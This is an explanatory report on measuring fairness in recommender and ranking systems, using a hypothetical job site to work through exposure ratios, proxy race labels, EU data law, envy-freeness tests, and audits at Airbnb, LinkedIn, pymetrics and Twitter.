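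The method has since changed. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) provides scores for how much information remains after blurring, which help analysts use no more data than a question requires. *Core Mondrian* (2025) presents a new blurring algorithm, because the older tools applied the same blurring to a whole column and lost too much detail in complex datasets.

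The latest published results are in Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update*. In 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap had fallen from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. But attempts by guests perceived as Black still failed 37% more often than those by guests perceived as white, down from 46% more often in 2021.

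LinkedIn's method keeps the data inside the company but divides it between two teams. The responsible-AI team has the race estimates, which combine BISG with members' own answers, and the product team has the ranking scores and outcomes. Software first changes 5.26% of the self-reported labels at random, so that nobody can be sure any one of them is true, and blurs the most confident estimates. Both teams encrypt the member IDs so they can match their records without revealing whose they are. The product team also encrypts its results in a way that still allows addition. The responsible-AI team can then calculate weighted totals for each group without reading anyone's results, and the product team decrypts only the final group figures. The software deletes the member-level data afterwards.

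Osoba and colleagues report two measurements made this way. One compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else in a system that ranked members. The other compared six groups in a system that recommended items to members. Neither showed a statistically significant disparity, but this offers limited reassurance because many members' surnames and addresses are weak indicators of their race. These members count almost equally towards every group, which shrinks the measured gaps. In the second test, every group's score was also below 80% of the figure for the system's full test data, probably because LinkedIn had to exclude members abroad and in some American states. The groups compared may therefore not represent the system's users.

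Both designs protect people better against a leak or a curious employee than against a company determined to misuse the data. LinkedIn already has its members' names and locations, so it could run BISG on them at any time.

### How wrong labels change the result

Suppose that recruiters on Ferrywork contact 20% of Black job seekers and 30% of white ones, and that a fifth of the people given each label actually belong to the other group. The contact rate will be 22% for those labelled Black (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30) and 28% for those labelled white, so the audit will measure a 6-point gap when the true gap is 10 points. With errors of this kind, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the shares of each labelled group that are wrongly labelled.

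A method with high overall accuracy can still make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users belong to a minority, and a method correctly labels 80% of the minority and 95% of the majority. It is right for 93.5% of users, but 45 of the 125 people it labels as minority members (36%) belong to the majority. About 2% of the people it labels as majority members are also mislabeled. Together, these errors shrink a 10-point gap to about 6.2 points.

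Both calculations assume that wrongly labelled people fare like the rest of their true group. When labels are based on addresses, wrongly labelled people may instead fare like their neighbours. For example, suppose two districts are of equal size, one 80% Black and 20% white and the other the reverse. Recruiters contact 20% of job seekers in the first and 30% in the second, regardless of race. The true contact rates are 22% for Black job seekers and 28% for white ones, a gap of 6 points. A method that labels everyone in the first district Black and everyone in the second white will measure rates of 20% and 30%. A fifth of the people in each labelled group are mislabelled, as before, but the measured gap is now 10 points instead of 6.

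In practice, using estimated race can make a disparity look smaller or larger. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects when they linked the self-reported race of voters in North Carolina to car-insurance prices in their zip codes. They also review earlier mortgage studies, which found errors in both directions. American regulators had used BISG against the car lender Ally. A study of car lending by the consultancy CRA found that the method inflated disparities for African Americans by 87%, according to the trade magazine FI Showroom. By contrast, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, conclude that BISG generally understates disparities.

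McCartan and colleagues offer a correction that assumes surnames don't affect the outcome once race, location and other recorded traits are taken into account. This is doubtful for Ferrywork, whose recruiters see surnames and may react to them. A safer check is to collect self-reported labels from a random sample, measure the disparity with both sets of labels, and report both figures. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out that the usual margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates, so auditors shouldn't rely too much on them.

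### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits using data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other "special categories" unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in law. Gender and age are not special categories, so Ferrywork needs only an ordinary legal basis to use them. Estimating ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the prohibition, since the estimate is still data about a person's ethnic origin.

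Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 let developers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The permission now also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. For these newly covered groups, the suspected bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. A job site should be able to show this more easily than a music service.

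The safeguards are strict. A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, secure the data, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also keep other parties from receiving or accessing the data, which could make it hard for a European company to copy Airbnb's use of an outside partner.

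Article 4a permits these newly covered companies to look for bias but doesn't require them to. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, must examine their data for bias, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for such systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the Council of the European Union (2026) in June.

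### Whether the data are worth the risk

The main objection to collecting such data is that it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Someone could steal a list of users' ethnicity or religion, identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, or use the labels to discriminate. Osoba and colleagues accept these risks and add that they grow with the amount of data and the time a company keeps it. But they argue that without any measurement by race, important biases would remain undetectable. Airbnb's 2021 figures support this argument, because every group's booking success rate was above 90% and an overall average would have hidden the gap between Black and white guests.

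The reply shows that someone needs labels for a while, but not that a company needs them for every user or permanently. A random sample is often enough, and a company that doesn't intend to act on a disparity has no good reason to collect even that. The right approach also depends on the attribute. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a leaked list of gay users could send them to prison, so it would be better to look for unfair treatment by interviewing volunteers without recording their names. Asking job seekers whether they have small children is less dangerous, but employers who don't want to hire mothers could use the answers. Ferrywork should store the answers separately from job seekers' profiles, keep them out of reach of recruiters and the ranking model, and delete them when the round ends.

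## Measuring disparities in ranked lists

Suppose a recruiter searches Ferrywork for a warehouse manager and gets a list of ten job seekers, with women in places 2, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Women hold half the places, but a man comes first and three of the last four are women. Recruiters look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so counting places overstates how much attention the women will get.

### Position weights and exposure

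An auditor can correct for this by giving each rank a position weight, which represents the attention that someone at that rank can expect. The usual formula is:

Position weight = 1 ÷ log2(rank + 1)

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Man | Woman | Man | Man | Woman | Man | Woman | Man | Woman | Woman |
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 0.315 | 0.301 | 0.289 |

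The women's weights add up to 1.94 and the men's to 2.60, so women get 42.7% of the list's exposure. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) defines a group's exposure as the average for its members, which here is 0.39 for women and 0.52 for men. Dividing the women's average by the men's gives an exposure ratio of 0.75, which means a woman on this list can expect three quarters of the attention that a man can.

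One list is too little evidence. If men and women alternated, starting with a man, the ratio of women's total weight to men's would be only 0.80, because someone has to come first. If a list had no men, the ratio could not be calculated, because men's weight would be zero. It is therefore better to add up each group's weights over thousands of searches and then divide than to average the ratios of single lists.

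The result also depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights for all ten places, the ratio is 1. Rampisela's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes an alternative in which each place gets a fixed fraction of the weight of the place above it. Researchers have used fractions of 0.8, which would lower the ratio for Ferrywork's list to 0.66, and 0.5, which would lower it to 0.41.

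The weight of each place in a ranking should match the share of users who look at it. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) suggests measuring that share directly with eye-tracking or estimating it by swapping results. Ferrywork could swap the people in first and fifth place in a random 1% of searches and compare how often recruiters click on the same people in each place.

### Three baselines and three results

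The ratio of 0.75 is a problem only if women should have received as much exposure as men. Whether they should have depends on the baseline, the distribution the auditor treats as fair. Suppose women are half of Ferrywork's job seekers but only 40% of those qualified to manage a warehouse. Suppose also that the ranking model estimates the chance that a recruiter will want to contact each person on the list, and that these estimates average 60% for the five women and 66% for the five men.

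| Baseline | Women's fair share of exposure | Adjusted ratio | Result if the limit is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population: all job seekers | 50% | 0.75 | Fails |
| Eligible pool: qualified job seekers | 40% | 1.12 | Passes |
| Relevance: estimated chance of contact | 47.6% | 0.82 | Passes narrowly |

To get the adjusted ratio, the auditor divides each group's actual share of exposure by its fair share, then divides the women's result by the men's. With the eligible pool as the baseline, the ratio is (42.7 ÷ 40) ÷ (57.3 ÷ 60), or 1.12, so men get slightly less than their fair share of exposure.

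Each baseline has a weakness. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) links equal exposure to the assumption that "we're all equal", so it suits an auditor who believes that gaps in recorded qualifications come from discrimination. It is less suitable when few members of a group want the job or could do it. Using the eligible pool avoids that problem, and Meta's "variance" measure for ads similarly compares the people who saw an ad with those eligible to see it. But someone has to define eligibility. If Ferrywork required five unbroken years in management for eligibility, it would remove many mothers from the pool and then find that the list represented the pool well.

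Under the relevance baseline, exposure should be proportional to relevance. Sorting people by relevance often fails to achieve this, even when the scores are accurate, because small differences in score become large differences in position. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give the example of three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting puts all the men first. With the usual weights, the men average 0.71 and the women 0.39, so a difference of 0.03 in relevance costs the women 45% of their exposure. (Singh and Joachims put the loss at 30%, which seems to be the difference between the two averages rather than the proportional loss.)

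The relevance baseline is least reliable when the scores come from the model under audit. If the model underrated Ferrywork's women and their true average was also 66%, the adjusted ratio would be 0.75 again. The auditor should get relevance scores from another source, such as experienced recruiters who rate profiles without names or photos. Clicks are another possible source, but clicks from prejudiced recruiters would make a biased list look fair.

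### Representation and divergence

The simplest measure for a ranked list is a group's representation in the top k places:

Representation = members of the group in the first k places ÷ k

On Ferrywork's list, women hold 33% of the top three places, 40% of the top five and 50% of the top ten. An auditor who sets the cut-off, k, after seeing the list can therefore choose which of these shares to report. Singh and Joachims mention a stricter approach by Zehlike and colleagues, which requires the protected group's share to stay above a minimum at every cut-off.

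Measures of divergence compare the list with the baseline at every cut-off and combine the results into one number. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) uses two of them, including one that Geyik and colleagues applied to LinkedIn's search for job candidates. For the first k places, the divergence is:

Divergence = the sum over all groups of p × log2(p ÷ q)

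Here p is the group's share of the first k places and q is its share in the baseline. A group with no places adds nothing to the sum. The auditor calculates the sum for k = 1, 2 and so on, multiplies each result by the position weight for that k, adds them up and divides by the sum of the weights. The score would be 0 if every group's share matched the baseline at every k.

Ferrywork's list scores 0.26 against a 50% baseline. Swapping every man and woman would give the same score, so the number doesn't show which group is worse off. The measure is most useful for comparing several groups at once, such as six ethnic groups, but the auditor should report each group's share alongside it.

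### Quality for different groups of users

Job seekers are the users of Ferrywork's daily list, so an auditor should check whether the postings suit different groups equally well. NDCG, the score that LinkedIn uses for its job search, is a common choice. For a simple version, the auditor adds up the position weights of the relevant postings and divides by the highest total that the same number of postings could reach. If a job seeker's only two relevant postings are in second and fifth place, the score is (0.631 + 0.387) ÷ (1 + 0.631), or 0.62. The disparity is then:

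Quality gap = average score of one group − average score of the other

A small gap between groups can mean that the system serves all of them badly. When Rampisela and colleagues had language models recommend job titles, one model's average scores for its best- and worst-served groups differed by only 0.083, the smallest gap of any model. But its overall average score was 0.025, half that of another model whose gap was 0.333. By the Gini index, which takes the average into account, the model with the higher average was fairer (0.740 compared with 0.834). The groups were also tiny, as the 523 users fell into 36 groups with a median of seven people, and some groups had only one.

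Rampisela's thesis proposes accounting for individual fairness by comparing users in pairs and multiplying each difference in recommendation quality by how similar the two users are. A gap between two nurses with the same experience then counts for more than an equal gap between a nurse and a lorry driver.

### Envy-freeness

Some users are harder to serve because their tastes are unusual or few items suit them. A company can then equalise quality only by giving everyone else worse recommendations. In *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2022) simulated this with listening data from the music site Last.fm. Pushing the system towards equal quality reduced total user satisfaction by 10%, and 61% of users would have been noticeably better off with someone else's recommendations.

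Do and colleagues propose checking for envy-freeness instead. A system is envy-free if no user would be better off with another user's recommendations. For every pair of users A and B:

value to A of B's recommendations ≤ value to A of A's own recommendations + a small tolerance

This allows for differences in taste. If a woman on Ferrywork prefers part-time work, showing her fewer management postings than it shows her brother doesn't make her envious in this sense. But if she would have found his postings more useful than her own, the system has failed her. The auditor compares her satisfaction with the two lists, and never has to compare her satisfaction with his.

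Past data can't show how she would have responded to postings she never saw, so the audit requires a live experiment:

1. Draw a random sample of users and, for each one, a random sample of other users to compare with.
2. On some visits, show the user what the system would have recommended to one of the others. On the rest, show the normal recommendations.
3. Record how the user responds, and update a confidence interval for the value of each set of recommendations.
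4. Drop a comparison once the other person's recommendations are clearly no better than the user's own, allowing for the tolerance.
5. Report envy if another person's recommendations are clearly better. If no comparisons remain for any user, certify the system.

The tests by Do and colleagues used 41 users with 75 comparisons each, and a site with a billion users would need the same sample size. A pass supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of users would be noticeably better off with the recommendations of at most a tenth of the other users.

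The audit can make the service worse for the people in it. To limit this, the auditor caps the average loss, for example at 5% of normal quality, and the software returns to normal recommendations whenever another swap might exceed the cap. In the simulations, swaps lowered quality somewhat for users when the system was envy-free, but envious users gained because the audit found them better recommendations. A stricter cap reduced the loss but could make the audit much longer.

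The audit's length may be the bigger problem. The theoretical limit on its duration grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect. With 75 comparisons and a tolerance of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this suggests about 75 × 400, or 30,000 recommendations per user, though the estimate leaves out constants and logarithms that could change the figure considerably. That might be feasible for short videos, but Ferrywork sends one list a day. A tolerance of 0.2 would cut the number to about 1,900, but the audit would miss smaller differences. The method also assumes that preferences stay the same during the audit.

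A recommender can pass an envy-freeness audit and still serve its users poorly. Do and colleagues simulated a very simple recommender that gave everyone the same popular items, so no user envied another's recommendations. The criterion also takes preferences as given. Women who have learned that employers reject them for management jobs may ignore those postings, and an audit would then find no envy. Fairness to users can also conflict with fairness to providers, because giving groups of items exposure in proportion to their relevance can create envy between users.

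### Where the measures fail or disagree

Rampisela's thesis examines more than 29 measures of fairness and finds serious faults in many of them. It deals mainly with measures for individual items, individual users and groups of users, because other researchers had already studied measures for groups of items. Some measures divide by zero in ordinary situations. With certain numbers of users and items, one gives a perfect score whatever the system recommends. Others cannot reach their best score. If a site has 10,000 postings and room to show 5,000, at least half must get no exposure, so a measure that requires equal exposure for all will score even the best possible result as unfair.

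The divergence measure also has this last fault. A list of five men and five women scores 0.23 at best, when men and women alternate, and 0.69 at worst, when all the men or all the women come first. Rampisela rescaled the measures she could correct so that the best and worst possible results sit at the two ends of the scale. Doing the same here changes the warehouse list's score from 0.26 to 0.06, where 0 is the best possible and 1 the worst. By this measure the list is almost perfectly fair, although its exposure ratio was 0.75 with the same baseline and position weights. This is because divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a modest but consistent disadvantage barely affects it.

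*Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (2024) tests measures that combine fairness to items with relevance to users. It applies them to four recommenders on four datasets, each with and without a step that promotes rarely shown items. The fairest system was almost never the most relevant one. On the Last.fm data, the most relevant system scored 0.261 on NDCG, a measure of relevance, while the system that was fairest by most measures scored 0.102. The combined measures also differed on which system was best. On one set of film ratings, the systems scored close to the unfair extreme on one measure, about a quarter of the way along the scale on a second, and close to perfect fairness on a third.

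An auditor should report fairness and relevance separately, and shouldn't describe a score as "close to zero" without calculating the best and worst possible scores. For groups in a ranked list, the exposure ratio is probably the best main measure, because readers can understand it and it shows which group is worse off. Representation in the top few places is a useful check on whether the result depends on the position weights.

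### What past data cannot show

Ferrywork can use its stored data to calculate exactly how a new ranking model would have changed women's exposure, but not how recruiters would have responded. Its logs record clicks only on people whom the old model showed, and most evaluations count everyone else as irrelevant. A new model that shows good candidates whom the old one didn't show may therefore look worse in a test on past data. Rampisela warns that tests on stored data and tests on real users can give conflicting results.

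People also adapt to what they are shown. If Ferrywork showed women 12 management postings per 100 instead of 8, they might apply at the same rate, or at a lower rate if the extra postings suited them less well. They might also start to see themselves as candidates for management and apply more. Employers could respond to the new applicants in ways the old data doesn't cover, and the next month's training data would then reflect all of these changes. An auditor can estimate the immediate response by trying the change on a random sample of users, but a short trial won't show the long-term effects.

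Past recommendations also don't reliably show what caused a disparity. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that a recommendation depends on the training data, the user's history and the algorithm. If a user sees only dog videos, the algorithm may be limiting what they see, or they may just like dogs. Akpinar and colleagues suggest changing one input at a time and running the system again, which an auditor can do without seeing the code.

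Akpinar and colleagues define two measures of this kind. Reachability is the highest chance of being recommended a particular item that a user can achieve by changing a limited number of entries in their own history. If a nurse on Ferrywork edits her profile and searches for management jobs for a week but still sees only nursing posts, those jobs have low reachability for her. Stability measures how much one user's recommendations can change when a few other users change their behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues did not test either measure on a real system. Both measures apply to individuals, so an auditor would still need to compare the results between groups.

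### Uncertainty and thresholds

American guidance on hiring looks for a disparity that is both large and unlikely to be due to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply it in two parts. One group's selection rate must be less than 80% of the most selected group's, and the following statistic must be at least 1.96:

z = (difference between the rates) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

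Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose that recruiters contact 12 of 40 older job seekers and 20 of 40 younger ones. The ratio is 0.60, well below the limit, but z is only 1.83. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1 to 41 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero or very large. With ten times as many people and the same rates, z would be 5.8 and the interval would run from 13 to 27 points. An auditor with the smaller sample should report that the evidence is inconclusive, because readers could take "no significant disparity" to mean that the system passed.

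This formula doesn't work for exposure, because one person can move up a list only if another moves down. Instead, the auditor can draw a random sample of the real searches, allowing repeats, and recalculate the exposure ratio. If the auditor does this 1,000 times, the middle 95% of the ratios is a reasonable confidence interval. If the same few job seekers appear in most of the searches, this method will understate the uncertainty, and the auditor should resample the job seekers as well.

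Testing many groups produces false alarms, as in the earlier example where chance alone would make about nine of 180 groups appear to be treated unfairly. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the disparities that an audit reports. The auditor sorts the results from smallest to largest p-value (the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference) and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The last result that falls below its limit counts as a disparity, and so do all those before it. For five tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method keeps three disparities, whereas an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would keep four.

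Corrections like this also make real disparities easier to miss. Ferrywork's three planned comparisons need little correction. If the auditor searches hundreds of combinations for anything unusual, a correction is essential, and it would be sensible to check any findings on new data.

The four-fifths limit is a convention, and it can be far too lenient when success is common. In Airbnb's 2023 figures, the booking success rate of guests perceived as Black was 0.985 times that of guests perceived as white. That ratio passes easily, although attempts by guests perceived as Black failed 37% more often. A company should set a limit for each fairness category according to how much harm a gap would do, and compare that limit with the whole confidence interval. With a limit of 0.8, an exposure ratio of 0.75 fails if its interval runs from 0.71 to 0.79, but the auditor needs more data if the interval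 runs from 0.65 to 0.86.

### How pooled results hide disparities

Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each of two jobs. A screening tool recommends 500 of the white applicants for each job, but it recommends 700 of the Black applicants for the warehouse job and 300 for the finance job. For the finance job, the tool therefore recommends Black applicants at 0.6 times the rate of white applicants. Pooling the two jobs hides this disparity because the combined rate is 50% for each group.

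Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, found disparities that pooling had hidden. They studied pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The company gave them data on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. A model scored each application from 0 to 1 and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone else.

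Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate was 0.90 times the highest, so the tool passed the four-fifths rule, as it had in the company's own earlier analysis. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

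| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of pooled selection rates to white applicants' rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions that failed, before correcting for many tests | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Positions that failed, after correction | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the most selected group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

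In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana described the pattern to Dunham (2026) as roughly a model selecting too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Grouping similar positions was not enough to reveal the pattern. For management jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but nine of the 34 positions failed before correction and five still failed after it. This matters for regulation because the official guidance for New York's bias-audit law appears to let auditors merge data from different employers.

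About 60% of applicants in the study had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this makes their totals too low, because they could not count those applicants or test positions with too few labels. But they also compared each group with the group that had the highest rate for that position, which probably makes the totals too high, because the highest rate in a small sample is partly luck. They had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. Other vendors' tools, such as those that read CVs, may behave differently.

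The data also showed a harm to individuals that comparing groups would have missed. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 positions before the risk of rejection from all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. One likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a poor performance could affect many applications. By contrast, when the team reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to the rate expected by chance.

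Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring disparities separately for each position. Ferrywork would struggle to do this, because most of its 3,000 employers run too few searches for a reliable test. It could test the large employers individually and check the small ones together without averaging their gaps. The auditor would calculate the gap between women's and men's exposure for each small employer, then shuffle the gender labels within each employer's lists many times and recalculate. If the real gaps vary more widely than the shuffled ones, some employers' lists are skewed, even if the average gap is zero. The test would not show which ones, but it would give Ferrywork a reason to collect more data on them.

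## Audits run inside the company

A company's own staff can examine a recommender in ways that outsiders can't. Ferrywork's engineers have a record of every list the site has shown, including the postings that nobody clicked. They can give a random sample of job seekers a different ranking and compare the results, and they can test a new model before it affects anyone. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) points out that outsiders usually examine a system after launch and often see only its outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. But in-house auditors work for the company whose system might fail the audit.

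### Twitter's audit of political amplification

In October 2021, Twitter (now X) published an in-house audit of whether its feed gave some political parties more exposure than others. The audit used an experiment that only Twitter could have run. When the company started ranking its Home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this control group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. According to The Conversation, the two groups had about 11.6 million and 46.5 million users. Many of these accounts were dormant, but nearly 2 million people in the control group used Twitter daily.

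The reach of a set of posts was the number of people who had at least one of them on screen for half a second. The auditors then calculated:

Amplification = (share of ranked-timeline users reached ÷ share of chronological-timeline users reached) − 1

A score of 0% means that ranking doesn't change a party's reach, and 100% means that ranking doubles it. Ferrywork could run a similar experiment by giving 2,000 job seekers a list of local postings with the newest first. If 10 of every 100 postings on that list were for management jobs, compared with 12 for men and 8 for women on the ranked list, then ranking would have raised the number of management postings men see by 20% and lowered the number women see by 20%.

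Huszár and colleagues studied 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. They chose countries with at least 100,000 accounts in the control group and a reliable list of politicians' accounts. (They dropped Turkey because they could identify only 110 accounts for its 600 members of parliament.)

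Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing one; in Germany, the difference was not significant. In Canada, ranking raised the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In the United Kingdom, it raised the Conservatives' reach by 176% and Labour's by 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about social media.

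The result depended on how the auditors measured amplification. When they calculated it for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party share readers, and the party's reach counts each reader only once. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 100 people on the chronological timeline and 200 on the ranked one. If they never share a reader, the party's reach rises from 200 to 400 (100%). If they reach the same 100 people on the chronological timeline but different people on the ranked one, it rises from 100 to 400 (300%). Each politician's own reach rises by 100% in both cases.

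The results also depended on how news outlets were labelled. The auditors examined about 100 million tweets that linked to American outlets, using political ratings from two organisations. Under one set of ratings, ranking favoured partisan outlets over centrist ones and the right slightly over the left, while under the other, the main difference was that left-wing outlets gained less than the rest. Huszár and colleagues published the results for both sets of ratings and for both ways of counting politicians. A company that wanted to look neutral could have published only the figures for individual politicians.

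The experiment had limits. People with chronological timelines still saw posts that others had found through ranking and shared, so the measured effects were probably smaller than the true ones. Twitter also kept changing its ranking, partly in response to this experiment. A chronological timeline favors accounts that post often, so it is not a neutral standard of fairness. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, said amplification was not a problem in itself, according to Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’ but it doesn’t know why*.

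The auditors also did not explain the cause, even though they had full access to the system. CSMaP's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) offers one possibility. Conservative politicians were more often "ratioed", meaning that their posts drew many replies compared with likes, and a system that predicts engagement may show a post to more people because it draws angry replies. If so, Twitter could have given replies less weight, but it would still have had to decide whether the original result was unfair.

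### What became of the team

In 2021 Chowdhury's team, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META, unrelated to Facebook's owner), also invited the public to look for bias in the software that cropped photos for previews, and paid those who won the competition. The top entry showed that the software favoured slim, young faces with light or warm skin, and another found the same for English over Arabic script. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* praised this openness but warned that such teams are fragile, because executives who support them one month may cut their budget the next.

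Analytics Insight's *Musk Wanted Transparency in Twitter, Yet Fired the Team Behind It!* reports that Chowdhury told Wired that Twitter put the team's work on hold in 2022 because of Elon Musk's impending takeover. Three weeks before the takeover, the team released a paper on bias in content moderation without waiting for peer review. About a week after Musk took charge, the company fired all but one of the team's members, according to Business Insider. The team had been doing new research on political bias, former employees said in a report cited by Fortune (2023). Chowdhury later complained that people mistook such work for part of a "woke liberal agenda", in comments quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023).

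Twitter's openness in 2021 is good evidence that an in-house team can do a careful audit and publish an awkward result, but weak evidence that companies generally will. Platformer noted that the finding was unlikely to bring a full congressional investigation, and that Twitter was much smaller than Google or Facebook, so publishing was less risky for it.

### A procedure in five stages

Twitter could study political parties years after launch because it had set up the control group in advance. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, propose a procedure for auditing a system while a company is still building it. They call the work "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Each stage produces documents, which leave a record of what the company knew and decided. Suppose that Ferrywork wants to replace the model behind its recruiters' search.

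1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the model is for and whom it could harm. The product team supplies its requirements and the principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which at Ferrywork would cover older job seekers and mothers.
2. Mapping. The auditors find out who is building each part and interview them. They produce a map of the people involved, a map of the system and a record of the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them for testing.
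3. Artifact collection. The auditors use a checklist to confirm that the team has the necessary documents. These include a datasheet, which explains where the data came from, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The auditors can sometimes require the team to write any that are missing.
4. Testing. The auditors try to make the model fail, for example by submitting pairs of profiles that differ only in a career break. They record the results and make a chart that rates each risk as high, medium or low, according to its likelihood and severity.
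5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and update the risk analysis. Together with the engineers, they write a plan for fixing the problems. A design history file collects all the documents, and a summary report condenses them.

Managers then decide whether to launch the system, change it or abandon it. Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented projects. The first, a photo booth that detects smiles, needs only better data and a few design changes, but the company may have to cancel the second, a tool that screens families for child abuse.

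Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't cover how to choose which systems to audit or how close to equal the results for different groups must be. They describe the second question as a hard problem. Fast development makes it difficult to keep records. Auditors also share an interest with the company they are auditing, so an audit may become a way of managing the company's reputation. They add that industries such as aviation and finance rely on internal audits only as one part of a larger system of checks.

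Benbouzid and colleagues tried their own audit procedure on two real systems, and missing records limited both audits. The first system, which recommended settings for a safety component to engineers, was almost ready for the market. The auditors could not examine some of the data and models from its development because these were no longer accessible. The second was the vision system of a robot that helps elderly people, and that project had not yet produced enough documents for a full audit. They conclude that starting late makes an audit more expensive and the causes of failures harder to trace. Engineers can at least learn from an early first round which records to keep.

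### How engineers work in practice

Interviews that Yan and colleagues conducted in 2022 suggest that everyday practice is much less orderly. Each company involved had more than a billion customers a year. All 11 participants said they spent at most 10% of their working time on fairness, or half a day a week. Most were neutral about whether they should have more time for it, and one said it made sense for the company to concentrate on metrics it considered important.

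The engineers first guessed where unfairness might arise and then wrote metrics to test their guesses. They relied mainly on experience from earlier projects, and one called the initial metrics "intuition-based". In a typical project, they eventually wrote more than five new metrics. About half of the engineers had trouble reusing their colleagues' metrics because nobody had recorded what the metrics were for. Academic metrics were often hard to adapt, and some engineers had no time to look for them.

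All seven companies had a separate fairness team, but it typically became involved only after the engineers had released a model for testing on real users. Its comments sometimes referred to an outdated design. Most engineers said they could decide whether to follow its advice. One said they would normally remove a single input if the fairness team asked, but would need a broader discussion about anything that took a lot of work. This arrangement favours easy repairs even when harder ones are more important.

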